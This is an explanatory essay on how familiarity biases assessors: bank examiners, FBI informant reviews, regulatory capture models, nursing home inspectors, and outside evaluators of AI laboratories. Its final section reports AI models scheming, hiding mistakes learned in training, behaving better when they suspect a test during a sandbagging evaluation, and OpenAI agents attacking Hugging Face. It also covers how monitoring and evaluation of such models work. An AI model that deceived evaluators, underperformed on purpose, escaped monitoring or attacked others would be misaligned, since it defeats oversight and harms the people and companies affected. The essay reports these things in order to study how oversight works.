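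The examiners' ratings leave more room for bias. They rated the bank's management of interest-rate risk satisfactory even though the bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on that risk since 2017, and they rated its liquidity satisfactory in the same year that they criticised its planning for withdrawals. The sharpest criticism came after the bank's growth moved it to a mostly new team in 2021. This would be expected if the previous team had grown used to the bank, but the new team was also larger and applied stricter standards, so it would probably have found more problems anyway.

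In his review, Barr blamed the bank's own board and managers first. He also faulted supervisors for not seeing how serious the problems were and for acting too slowly on the ones they did find. He criticised the Federal Reserve Board for loosening its rules and its approach to supervision. Staff said that under the previous leadership they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. Barr had an interest in blaming his predecessors' approach, because a different president had appointed him and he wanted stricter rules. But four years before the collapse, GAO had recommended in *Bank Supervision* that the Federal Reserve update its guidelines for escalating supervisory concerns, and the Federal Reserve had still not done so when the bank failed.

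The review also described a "consensus-driven environment" in which supervisors kept collecting evidence instead of acting. Beim heard much the same in New York in 2009. This complicates the case for committees. Several reviewers are less likely than one resident examiner to all be fond of the bank, but each may ask for more evidence, and the bank can fail while they wait.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

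American regulators have since moved towards lighter supervision. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced plans to cut about 30% of the staff in the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division by the end of 2026. The next month the Federal Reserve published instructions for examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule in October 2025 that would similarly limit when their examiners could issue formal criticisms.

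Supporters could cite Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote up dozens of problems but paid too little attention to interest-rate risk, which did the most damage. But weak management and missing policies are often the first faults an examiner can see, well before a bank loses money. Segarra's finding concerned a missing policy, and an examiner who reached the same conclusion under the new instructions might have more trouble persuading her superiors, even if she had spent little time with the bank.

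## Ways of separating assessment from cooperation, and their costs

Separation means any arrangement that keeps assessing a partner apart from cooperating with it. American bank supervisors adopted several such arrangements within a few years, so it is hard to tell what each one achieved. But one can roughly predict an arrangement's effects by asking which causes of favourable error it removes. These causes are liking the partner, generalising from ordinary dealings, depending on access, having a stake in the partner's success, and identifying with the partner.

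### What each arrangement can block

One option is to have a different office assess the partner. Suppose a restaurant chain lets a branch manager order vegetables from the same farmer for years, but someone at head office decides whether to renew the contract. She has never met the farmer and nobody will blame her for choosing him, so she has little reason to be lenient. But most of what she knows about him comes from the branch manager. If the manager hasn't mentioned late deliveries, her assessment will be too favorable even if she is impartial.

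Rotating assessors limits liking and identification, which usually take time to grow, and limits how much of their own past work they have to defend. It doesn't reduce dependence on access, because the successor needs the partner's information just as much. It also fails when the job itself gives the assessor a stake in the result, as it did for American advisers in Afghanistan. Studies of rotation among auditors have found mixed effects. Some of the benefit seems to come from assessors expecting a successor to look through their work, so an agency that moved people without warning might lose that benefit.

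If a partner chooses and pays its own assessor, a third party can do the choosing and paying instead. The assessor then no longer fears losing the work. In Gujarat, this change was part of a package that made pollution auditors far more truthful. It does little about liking or identification, since a centrally paid inspector can still grow fond of a factory manager over ten years. It is also irrelevant to the many partners who don't pay their assessors. The Phalangists, for example, didn't pay the Mossad's officers, who wanted information and cooperation from them.

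A back-check can reveal an error whatever its cause, though it doesn't remove any cause of bias. Even a small sample can deter a dishonest assessor. If engineers re-measure a random fifth of an auditor's readings and he has falsified ten, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A back-check won't deter an assessor who believes her own reports, but it can show her how far off she is. It works only when someone can measure the same thing twice. An engineer can return to a chimney a week later, but nobody can measure whether a militia will obey orders in a captured city before it is in one.

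An agency that doesn't have the resources to check every relationship can concentrate on the longest ones. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has rules of this kind for its informants.

### How the FBI reviews long-serving informants

An FBI agent who recruits an informant usually becomes his handler, who meets with him and reports what he says. The handler often knows the informant better than anyone else at the FBI, but also has an interest in his information being good. The best-known failure involved James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster whose crimes while he was an informant included murder. Bulger fled prosecution after his handler tipped him off. Largely because of that case, the Justice Department reviewed its guidelines on informants, and in 2006 it added special rules for those who had served more than five consecutive years.

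The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2019) describes validation as vetting an informant's credibility and assessing whether his information is true. A manager in the local field office reviews each informant's file every year. The guidelines also require FBI headquarters to carry out a fuller review after an informant has served for five years, and every five years after that. If he reports on criminal matters, a committee of FBI officials and Justice Department lawyers then decides whether the FBI may keep using him. Informants in national security cases are exempt from this last step. A handler who wants to keep the same informant for more than five years needs approval from the head of the field office, who must have a good reason and can't delegate the decision.

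This system combines a second office, a weak form of rotation and a review triggered by long service. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019), the FBI was not following much of it. In 2013 the FBI began using points to decide whom headquarters would review first, and long service alone could not put an informant in the top group. In 2015 it stopped giving points for long service. By May 2019, nearly half of the long-term informants were waiting for a review. Headquarters had cut its validation staff from 213 people in 2010 to 29. For more than a year, one agent did all the long-term reviews, and she said she lacked adequate training.

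The reviews were narrow. Staff looked in depth at only one year of an informant's file, even if he had served for ten, and did not corroborate what he had reported. Guidance discouraged staff from drawing conclusions, although the committee relied on their reports. One committee member said this put its members in "a terrible decision-making position".

The rule on handlers was also weak in practice. The FBI gave the auditors a sample of 37 informants who had kept the same handler for at least five years. Eight of these cases had no recorded reason. In the other 29, the reasons were generally that the informant trusted the handler, that the two had good rapport, or that the informant was productive. So field offices often justified exceptions by citing the close relationships the rule was meant to prevent. The auditors did not assess these reasons, which may have been good ones, since some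 informants would probably talk to nobody else. But the FBI produced no evidence that any head of a field office had ever refused an exception.

The committee seems to have done more. It made 414 decisions between February 2016 and November 2018. In about a third of them, it told the FBI to drop the informant or attached a condition, question or recommendation. One of the informants it rejected was a child sex offender.

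By then the FBI was putting most of its effort into a newer process, in which field offices chose which informants to send for review and then decided whether to keep them. They dropped 39 of 718, and headquarters agreed with every decision to keep the other 679. One official told DOJ OIG that field offices might be sending "softballs", meaning informants with no serious risk factors. The results of the two processes aren't directly comparable, because they covered different informants and the committee's third includes people it kept. Even so, if headquarters had judged independently, it would probably have disagreed at least once in 679 cases.

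FBI officials replied that long service wasn't a useful sign of risk. The auditors pointed to past misconduct, including an agent who had repeatedly entertained at least one long-term informant at home, but they did not compare misconduct among long-serving and newer informants. Handlers presumably drop many unreliable informants in the first few years, so those who remain could be more reliable than average. The audit is good evidence that the FBI neglected its safeguards, but not that five years is the right time for a review.

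### When a biased insider beats an ignorant outsider

A reviewer at headquarters usually knows much less about an informant than his handler does. Her opinion is worth having only if it removes more error through distance than it adds through ignorance. Statisticians combine the two in one measure:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance is the square of the standard deviation.

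Suppose two people rate a militia's reliability on a 100-point scale. A distant analyst is unbiased but knows so little about the militia that her estimates have a standard deviation of 20. Her mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 0 + 400 = 400. A liaison officer who has worked with the militia for years rates it 15 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8. His mean squared error is 225 + 64 = 289, so he is more accurate overall despite his bias.

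If the two assessors' errors are independent, the average of their estimates is more accurate than either estimate alone. Its bias is 7.5 and its variance is (400 + 64)/4 = 116, so its mean squared error is about 172. This is the main statistical argument for keeping both assessors instead of replacing the close one.

Much of this gain depends on the analyst having her own information. If she gets some of her facts from the liaison officer's reports, she will tend to make his mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average has a mean squared error of about 212. If she also picks up some of his bias and rates the militia 10 points too high, the figure rises to about 312, which is worse than the liaison officer alone. A government that consulted both would believe it had a second opinion, although hers would mostly repeat his.

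The mean squared error also gives equal weight to an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size, but the person relying on the estimate may consider one worse than the other. Suppose a government will work with any militia that scores at least 60, and the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. The table uses the original figures, with independent errors.

| Who judges | Mean squared error | Chance of approving a militia that deserves 50 | Chance of rejecting a militia that deserves 70 |
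|---|---|---|---|
| Distant analyst | 400 | 31% | 31% |
| Liaison officer | 289 | 73% | 0.1% |
| Average of the two | 172 | 41% | 5% |

The liaison officer almost never rejects a good militia, but he approves a bad one nearly three-quarters of the time. About 97% of his errors are in the militia's favour. Even the average, which has by far the lowest mean squared error, approves a bad militia more often than the analyst does. If a wrong approval could lead to a massacre and a wrong rejection only means losing a useful ally, the government may be right to prefer the less accurate assessor.

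It would do better still if it knew the size of the liaison officer's bias. It could then subtract 15 from each of his estimates and reduce his mean squared error to 64. Back-checks are valuable partly because they can measure the bias. Without a measurement, the correction is a guess and may go in the wrong direction, as it would have for Ukraine.

### Supervisors who hide what they know

Economists have mostly studied a different problem, in which the supervisor knows the truth and has a reason to conceal it. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. Wu (2010), in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, disputes part of Tirole's analysis but uses the same set-up, in which the principal can be an owner, a buyer or anyone else whom the agent's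 work affects.

Suppose a town hires a contractor to build a road that will cost him either $8 million or $10 million, and sends an engineer to find out which. If she brings proof that the cost is $8 million, the town pays $8 million, and otherwise it pays $10 million. When the cost is $8 million, the contractor gains $2 million if she stays silent, so he could offer her up to that much. The town can promise her a larger reward for the proof, but that would use up everything it hoped to save. It can also make collusion harder. If a secret favour that costs the contractor $2 million is worth only $1 million to her, because she can't spend it openly, a reward of just over $1 million is enough. Or the town can offer a price between the two costs, so that the contractor has less to gain from her silence.

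A supervisor and an agent can collude without any false report. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish agreeing to misreport what the supervisor found from agreeing that she won't inspect at all. They show that the principal can ignore the second kind if inspection is cheap and likely to find something. In Gujarat, by contrast, a proper inspection often cost more than the fee. Tirole also warned, in an earlier version of his article from 1985, that coalitions within an organisation may greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

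Splitting tasks and information between regulators can also protect against capture, even when the regulators are self-interested, as Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. Roughly, each regulator knows too little to charge the firm the full price of his silence. Suppose an inspector has found one damaging fact about a company. His silence may be worth $4 million to the company or only $1 million, depending on what a second inspector has found. To be sure the company will accept his offer, he can't ask for more than $1 million, so the government can get him to report honestly with a much smaller reward. Laffont and Martimort point out that the result depends on regulators making only these safe offers. An inspector willing to risk a refusal might ask for more.

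Dividing the work between two assessors doesn't help much if both are sincere and both like the partner. Rewards are also less useful against sincere error, because the assessor isn't holding back proof. Rewards could even do harm if the principal pays for bad news that the assessor can invent. A liaison officer can write that a militia is unreliable without producing documents, as the town's engineer has to. Paying assessors for reports that agree with a back-check, as the researchers did in Gujarat, largely avoids this problem.

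The models most resemble familiarity bias when nobody makes an explicit deal. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that officials who hope for a job in the industry can learn what it rewards by watching what happened to their predecessors. Protection for whistleblowers won't stop this, because there is no agreement to expose. They caution that banning officials from taking industry jobs also has costs.

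### Giving a third party the same powers

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from the dilemma that repeated meetings and other conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also encourage capture and corruption. Rotating inspectors works against capture but makes cooperation harder.

They explain this with a repeated game. The firm can obey the rules in good faith or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible about small faults or punish whatever it can. Each side gets a payoff R if both cooperate and P if neither does. A side that exploits the other's cooperation gets T, and the side it exploits gets S. If both follow "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, cooperation lasts only if:

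δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S)

Here δ is how much a future meeting counts today: the usual discount for delay multiplied by the chance of another meeting. With invented payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, δ must be above 0.67 for cooperation to last. If the delay reduces the value of the next meeting to 95% and there is a 90% chance that it will happen, δ is about 0.86 and cooperation can last. If rotation cuts that chance to 60%, δ falls to 0.57 and cooperation breaks down. This assumes the relationship is between two individuals. Rotation may do much less damage if a new inspector keeps to her predecessor's understanding with the firm.

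A regulator who sympathizes with a firm gets less satisfaction from punishing it for trivial faults, so her payoff T falls and cooperation becomes easier. But she also minds less when the firm cheats, so S rises. If S rises above P, she would rather let the firm cheat than punish it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that some forms of capture are desirable and others harmful.

Their proposed solution, tripartism, brings in a public interest group, such as a trade union in a dispute over factory safety. The group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in the negotiations and be able to prosecute if the regulator didn't. The regulator and the firm could then stay close, because an outsider would notice if their relationship became too comfortable.

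The group may not even need to attend. One of the two men had worked at a federation of Australian consumer organisations in the early 1980s, when it could staff only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It declined seats on others but asked for their drafts and minutes. The federation trusted the standards body to warn it when a consumer representative was needed, because the body knew that if it didn't, the federation would probably find out and make trouble.

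Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical". The group given a seat could itself be captured, and someone has to choose that group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties campaign on the choice, or giving citizens vouchers to assign to the groups they favour. The group also has its own interests. A union might exaggerate a danger to win a pay dispute, just as an intelligence agency might disparage a rival's militia. Tripartism would be hard to use for informants or foreign militias because the information has to stay secret, although the prosecutors on the FBI's committee have a somewhat similar role.

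### Trust and capture among nursing home inspectors

Braithwaite also worked with the sociologist Toni Makkai on a long study of nursing home inspection in Australia, which gives some of the best evidence in favour of closeness. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) identified three distinct captured attitudes among inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, while those who hoped for a job in it were more likely to show the other two attitudes.

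But these attitudes and the inspectors' career histories and hopes explained little about how tough they were in practice. An inspector may feel sorry for an overworked matron and still record that the medicine cupboard was unlocked. This is a reason for caution about the surveys of auditors, which did not observe their conduct. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's background, and that banning moves to and from the industry was a mistaken remedy. Later research on such moves partly supports their conclusions. Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, reports that a growing number of studies either find no conclusive evidence of capture or find that these moves make regulators more aggressive.

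However, the study also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave. If this continued for years, the agency as a whole would become more lenient even if no individual inspector did, and rotating the inspectors who stayed would not help.

Inspectors' trust may also have improved care. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found that, among 410 nursing homes, compliance with care standards improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Inspectors didn't trust all homes equally, and intervened more in those that seemed untrustworthy or at risk of slipping into poor care. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend starting with dialogue and trust, and moving to punishment when a home abuses that trust.

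This result is hard to interpret causally. Managers who already meant to improve may have got on better with the inspectors, and the inspectors may have had good reason to trust them. In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge that they could not run randomised trials of different approaches to inspection. They report very high agreement between raters, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96, which makes random error in the ratings unlikely, but raters who shared a lenient standard would also agree. Trust was probably not the only factor. Using the same sample size, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, found partial support for the idea that homes in small organisations complied better when their chief executives thought inspectors would catch violations.

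An inspectorate can also do damage by becoming more distant from the companies it inspects. After a mining disaster in New South Wales, political pressure led the mines inspectorate to stop advising and persuading companies and to prosecute them more. Gunningham and Sinclair concluded from their fieldwork that the old approach could lead to capture, but that the new one could be "equally counterproductive" because inspectors and mining companies dealt with each other constantly and needed some trust.

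Hostility can also make inspectors lenient, so a mild penalty doesn't necessarily mean they were friendly with the facility. Braithwaite and colleagues describe an American nursing home with rats, untrained staff and no medication records for a month. The inspectors thought it should probably close. But they responded weakly because a lawyer for the facility had recently given them a rough time over another enforcement action, and they didn't want to go through that again.

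Australia's later record is a reason not to rely too heavily on trust. SmartCompany reported that inspectors had found 45 of Bupa's 72 nursing homes below health and safety standards, with residents at serious risk in 22. The regulator cut off funding and barred new residents at 13 homes, but years of reports and warnings had apparently not led management to act. The inspectors had seen the problems, so this looks more like weak enforcement than familiarity bias. But it is still evidence against a strategy that depends on regulators turning to punishment in time.

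### What separation costs

In the numerical example, replacing the experienced liaison officer with an unbiased newcomer reduces the mean squared error only if the newcomer's standard deviation is below 17, because the experienced officer's mean squared error is 289, or 17². A new bank examiner with good records to read might reach that level quickly, but a new liaison officer who doesn't speak the language might not reach it before his posting ends.

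Separate assessors also repeat each other's work. In 2019 the FBI's validation unit had 18 analysts, each of whom would complete two long-term reviews a quarter, or 144 a year between them. The committee that received the reviews met roughly every other month and could handle about 25 informants at a meeting. When an agency orders a second judgement but won't pay for it, people may keep to the approved procedure but lose sight of its purpose, which Braithwaite and colleagues call ritualism. In one American nursing home, inspectors had made the staff set goals for each resident, so the staff wrote easy goals, such as a resident controlling his "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day.

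People may also be less candid when they know somebody else will read what they write. Several FBI officials told DOJ OIG that field offices didn't want criticism of an informant in his file, because defence lawyers might obtain it and use it against him in court. One analyst could recommend a lie-detector test by telephone but not in his report. The next handler, who would not have worked with the informant and would most need the warning, might never see it.

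Finally, leaders can ignore a separate assessor, as Israel's ministers ignored Military Intelligence in 1982. This would be harder if leaders had to answer her objections in writing before overruling her. That requirement would slow urgent decisions, and some officials would write the same standard paragraph each time. But a later investigator would at least have a record of who received the warning and why they rejected it.

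## Outside evaluators of AI laboratories

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can mostly decide whether outsiders examine them, who those outsiders are and what they see, whereas American banks have to admit their examiners. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluations that test what a model can do, such as hacking into a company, look for behaviour that its developers didn't intend, or check whether the laboratory's safety procedures work. NPR found that the evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest.

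### Who the evaluators are and what they depend on

Small organisations, mostly nonprofits, do much of the outside evaluation of AI laboratories. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses what AI systems can do without human help and what might go wrong if they acted against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The nonprofits Transluce and Redwood Research study how to test and control AI systems, and SecureBio focuses on biological weapons.

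Commercial firms also evaluate models. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would work with the American government's AI safety institute to develop tests that laboratories could choose to use. The government institutes also rely on the companies' consent, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, and its British counterpart. Voluntary arrangements can still produce unwelcome findings. CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. It first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them, then built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

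METR's early work shows how little an evaluator could insist on. OpenAI let the group, then part of the Alignment Research Center, test early versions of GPT-4. The group couldn't train the model further to see what it might learn to do, and it never saw the version that OpenAI released. METR later described its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release.

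An evaluator who was unhappy with such terms had little protection. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) summarises a workshop held that year, at which the researcher Deb Raji said that AI auditors lacked protection against retaliation and had few standard procedures to follow.

Most of the evaluators' ties to the laboratories don't involve fees. METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the free use benefits it. It could probably replace that free use more easily than access to unreleased models, which only the laboratories can supply. The Stack reported that Anthropic has also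 offered money to outside groups that develop evaluations.

Former employment can also tie an evaluator to a laboratory. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. That rule would exclude a former employee who still held shares, but not one who had sold them and still saw old colleagues socially.

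### A risk report that companies could leave without notice

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI systems inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. The report describes better terms than METR had in its early work. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

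Each company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have risk scores of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 70, an average of 30. If the company that scored 70 sees its private report and leaves, the average in the public report falls to 20. The four remaining scores are accurate, but the report makes the industry look safer than it is. There is no evidence that any company left METR's exercise, but the terms were designed so that readers wouldn't know if one had.

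METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and, in response to their comments, made minor changes to correct errors or add information.

METR then explained how its ties to the companies had affected the report. It wrote that its work depends on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". This influenced its decision to offer the silent exit, and METR objected to fewer redactions than it might have. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions.

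Few assessors are this candid. Admoni made a similar admission about the Mossad, but only before a commission of inquiry, whereas METR volunteered its own and described particular choices. But those choices affected what METR published, and it may still have judged the companies accurately in private. A careful author would also drop a claim she couldn't defend, whoever it concerned, so the omissions would be better evidence of bias if METR had kept flattering claims that were equally weak.

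### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mainly tested a model shortly before its release. In a September 2026 post, Apollo Research argues that this is too late. It says tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one that led OpenAI's agents to attack the company Hugging Face that July, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

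Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine a model's training, including copies of the model saved along the way, the tasks it was given, the behaviour that earned rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model might learn halfway through training that it scores better when it hides its mistakes. By the end, it may hide them so well that someone who tests only the finished model won't find them.

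Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example from Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5. To see whether the model would deliberately do badly, Apollo led it to believe that high scores might stop its release. It answered almost every question correctly, which was reassuring. But OpenAI had also given Apollo records of the model's reasoning. In 52% of these cases, the records showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it would behave as its developers intended), against 0% in the comparison cases. A more distant evaluator, without those records, would have lacked this reason to doubt the good scores.

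This is a strong argument for access, though Apollo has an interest in it because it plans to sell or otherwise provide assessments of training. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, also holds that outside assessments complement internal ones but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well.

### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were first invited for two days on site, then invited back for a total of six. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a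 Reuters report, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

A separate pilot that summer gave METR and Redwood deeper access to OpenAI's monitoring system, but under tight control. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that could not leave the premises. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own.

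On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

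More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations soon set out what they thought embedding should involve. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, they asked for five things:

- The evaluating organisation should control its own reports. A laboratory should not own it, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
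- Each laboratory should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after redactions that are limited in time and scope. They should also be able to speak directly to the laboratory's board.
- They should have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.
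- They should have the access of a senior employee who does similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators benefit from secure funding and wide access, so these signatories had a stake in the conditions, though the conditions may still be sensible. They would protect an evaluator from pressure and financial ties, but they do less to address close working relationships. None of them limits how long an evaluator can stay with one laboratory or specifically mentions staff who used to work there.

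### Anthropic's first evaluators

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, conflicted with one of these conditions. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. That would be a financial conflict of interest even if Faculty's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic, much as Andersen's consulting fees from Enron were.

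Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were still arguing with evaluators over editorial independence, the evaluator's right to decide what it concludes and publishes. Both companies had endorsed it publicly, and Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators.

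Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods and conclusions. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

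Anthropic's rule for new firms is understandable, because a newcomer is more likely to misread a result or publish something dangerous by accident. But it also means an evaluator earns independence through a period of good relations with the company it assesses. Evaluators who quarrel with Anthropic early may never be allowed to publish freely.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.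 Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, outside the excluded subjects, Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Only METR is in the top tier, which gives it an employee's access and lets it publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval but don't have an employee's access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

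Anthropic also requires evaluators of its most advanced models to be independent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that this means owning no part of the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Faculty does not seem to meet that standard while Anthropic pays it. METR comes closer, but it too depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do the work.

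### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

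Goodfire's role is closer to contract research. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but it will also publish some of them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo's interview rules don't let it publish this on her word alone. It needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to make a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from office rumours, but information that exists only in employees' memories can't reach the public unless OpenAI agrees.

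The table compares the main arrangements as the laboratories and evaluators have described them. In every case, the laboratory chose its own evaluator.

| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the staff | Not announced | Not announced | OpenAI may have to approve them | OpenAI may have to approve them | OpenAI may have to approve them |
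| Who pays | METR accepts no fee | Anthropic | Not announced | METR accepts no fee | Not announced |
| Length of stay | Not announced | Not announced | Four months | Not announced | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Contact with employees | Like a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Undecided in September | People OpenAI selects, others on request | Not announced | People OpenAI approves |
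| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Undecided in September | Yes, in two reports | Yes, after redactions | Yes, but not results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Undecided in September | Confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material |
| Other work with the company | Earlier reviews, free use of models | Joint business group | Joint research on scheming | Earlier evaluations, free use of models | None announced |
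| Rotation | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### Critics of the terms

Critics focused on the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's agreements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "tell you what you're missing".

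The messages matter for the same reason a resident bank examiner learns more than a visiting one. An official document may describe a safety test as finished, while the people who ran it complain to each other that they had no time to do it properly. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but also objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI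 before any substantive conversation. An employee who remembers the dismissals might keep quiet, whatever the reason for them.

Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

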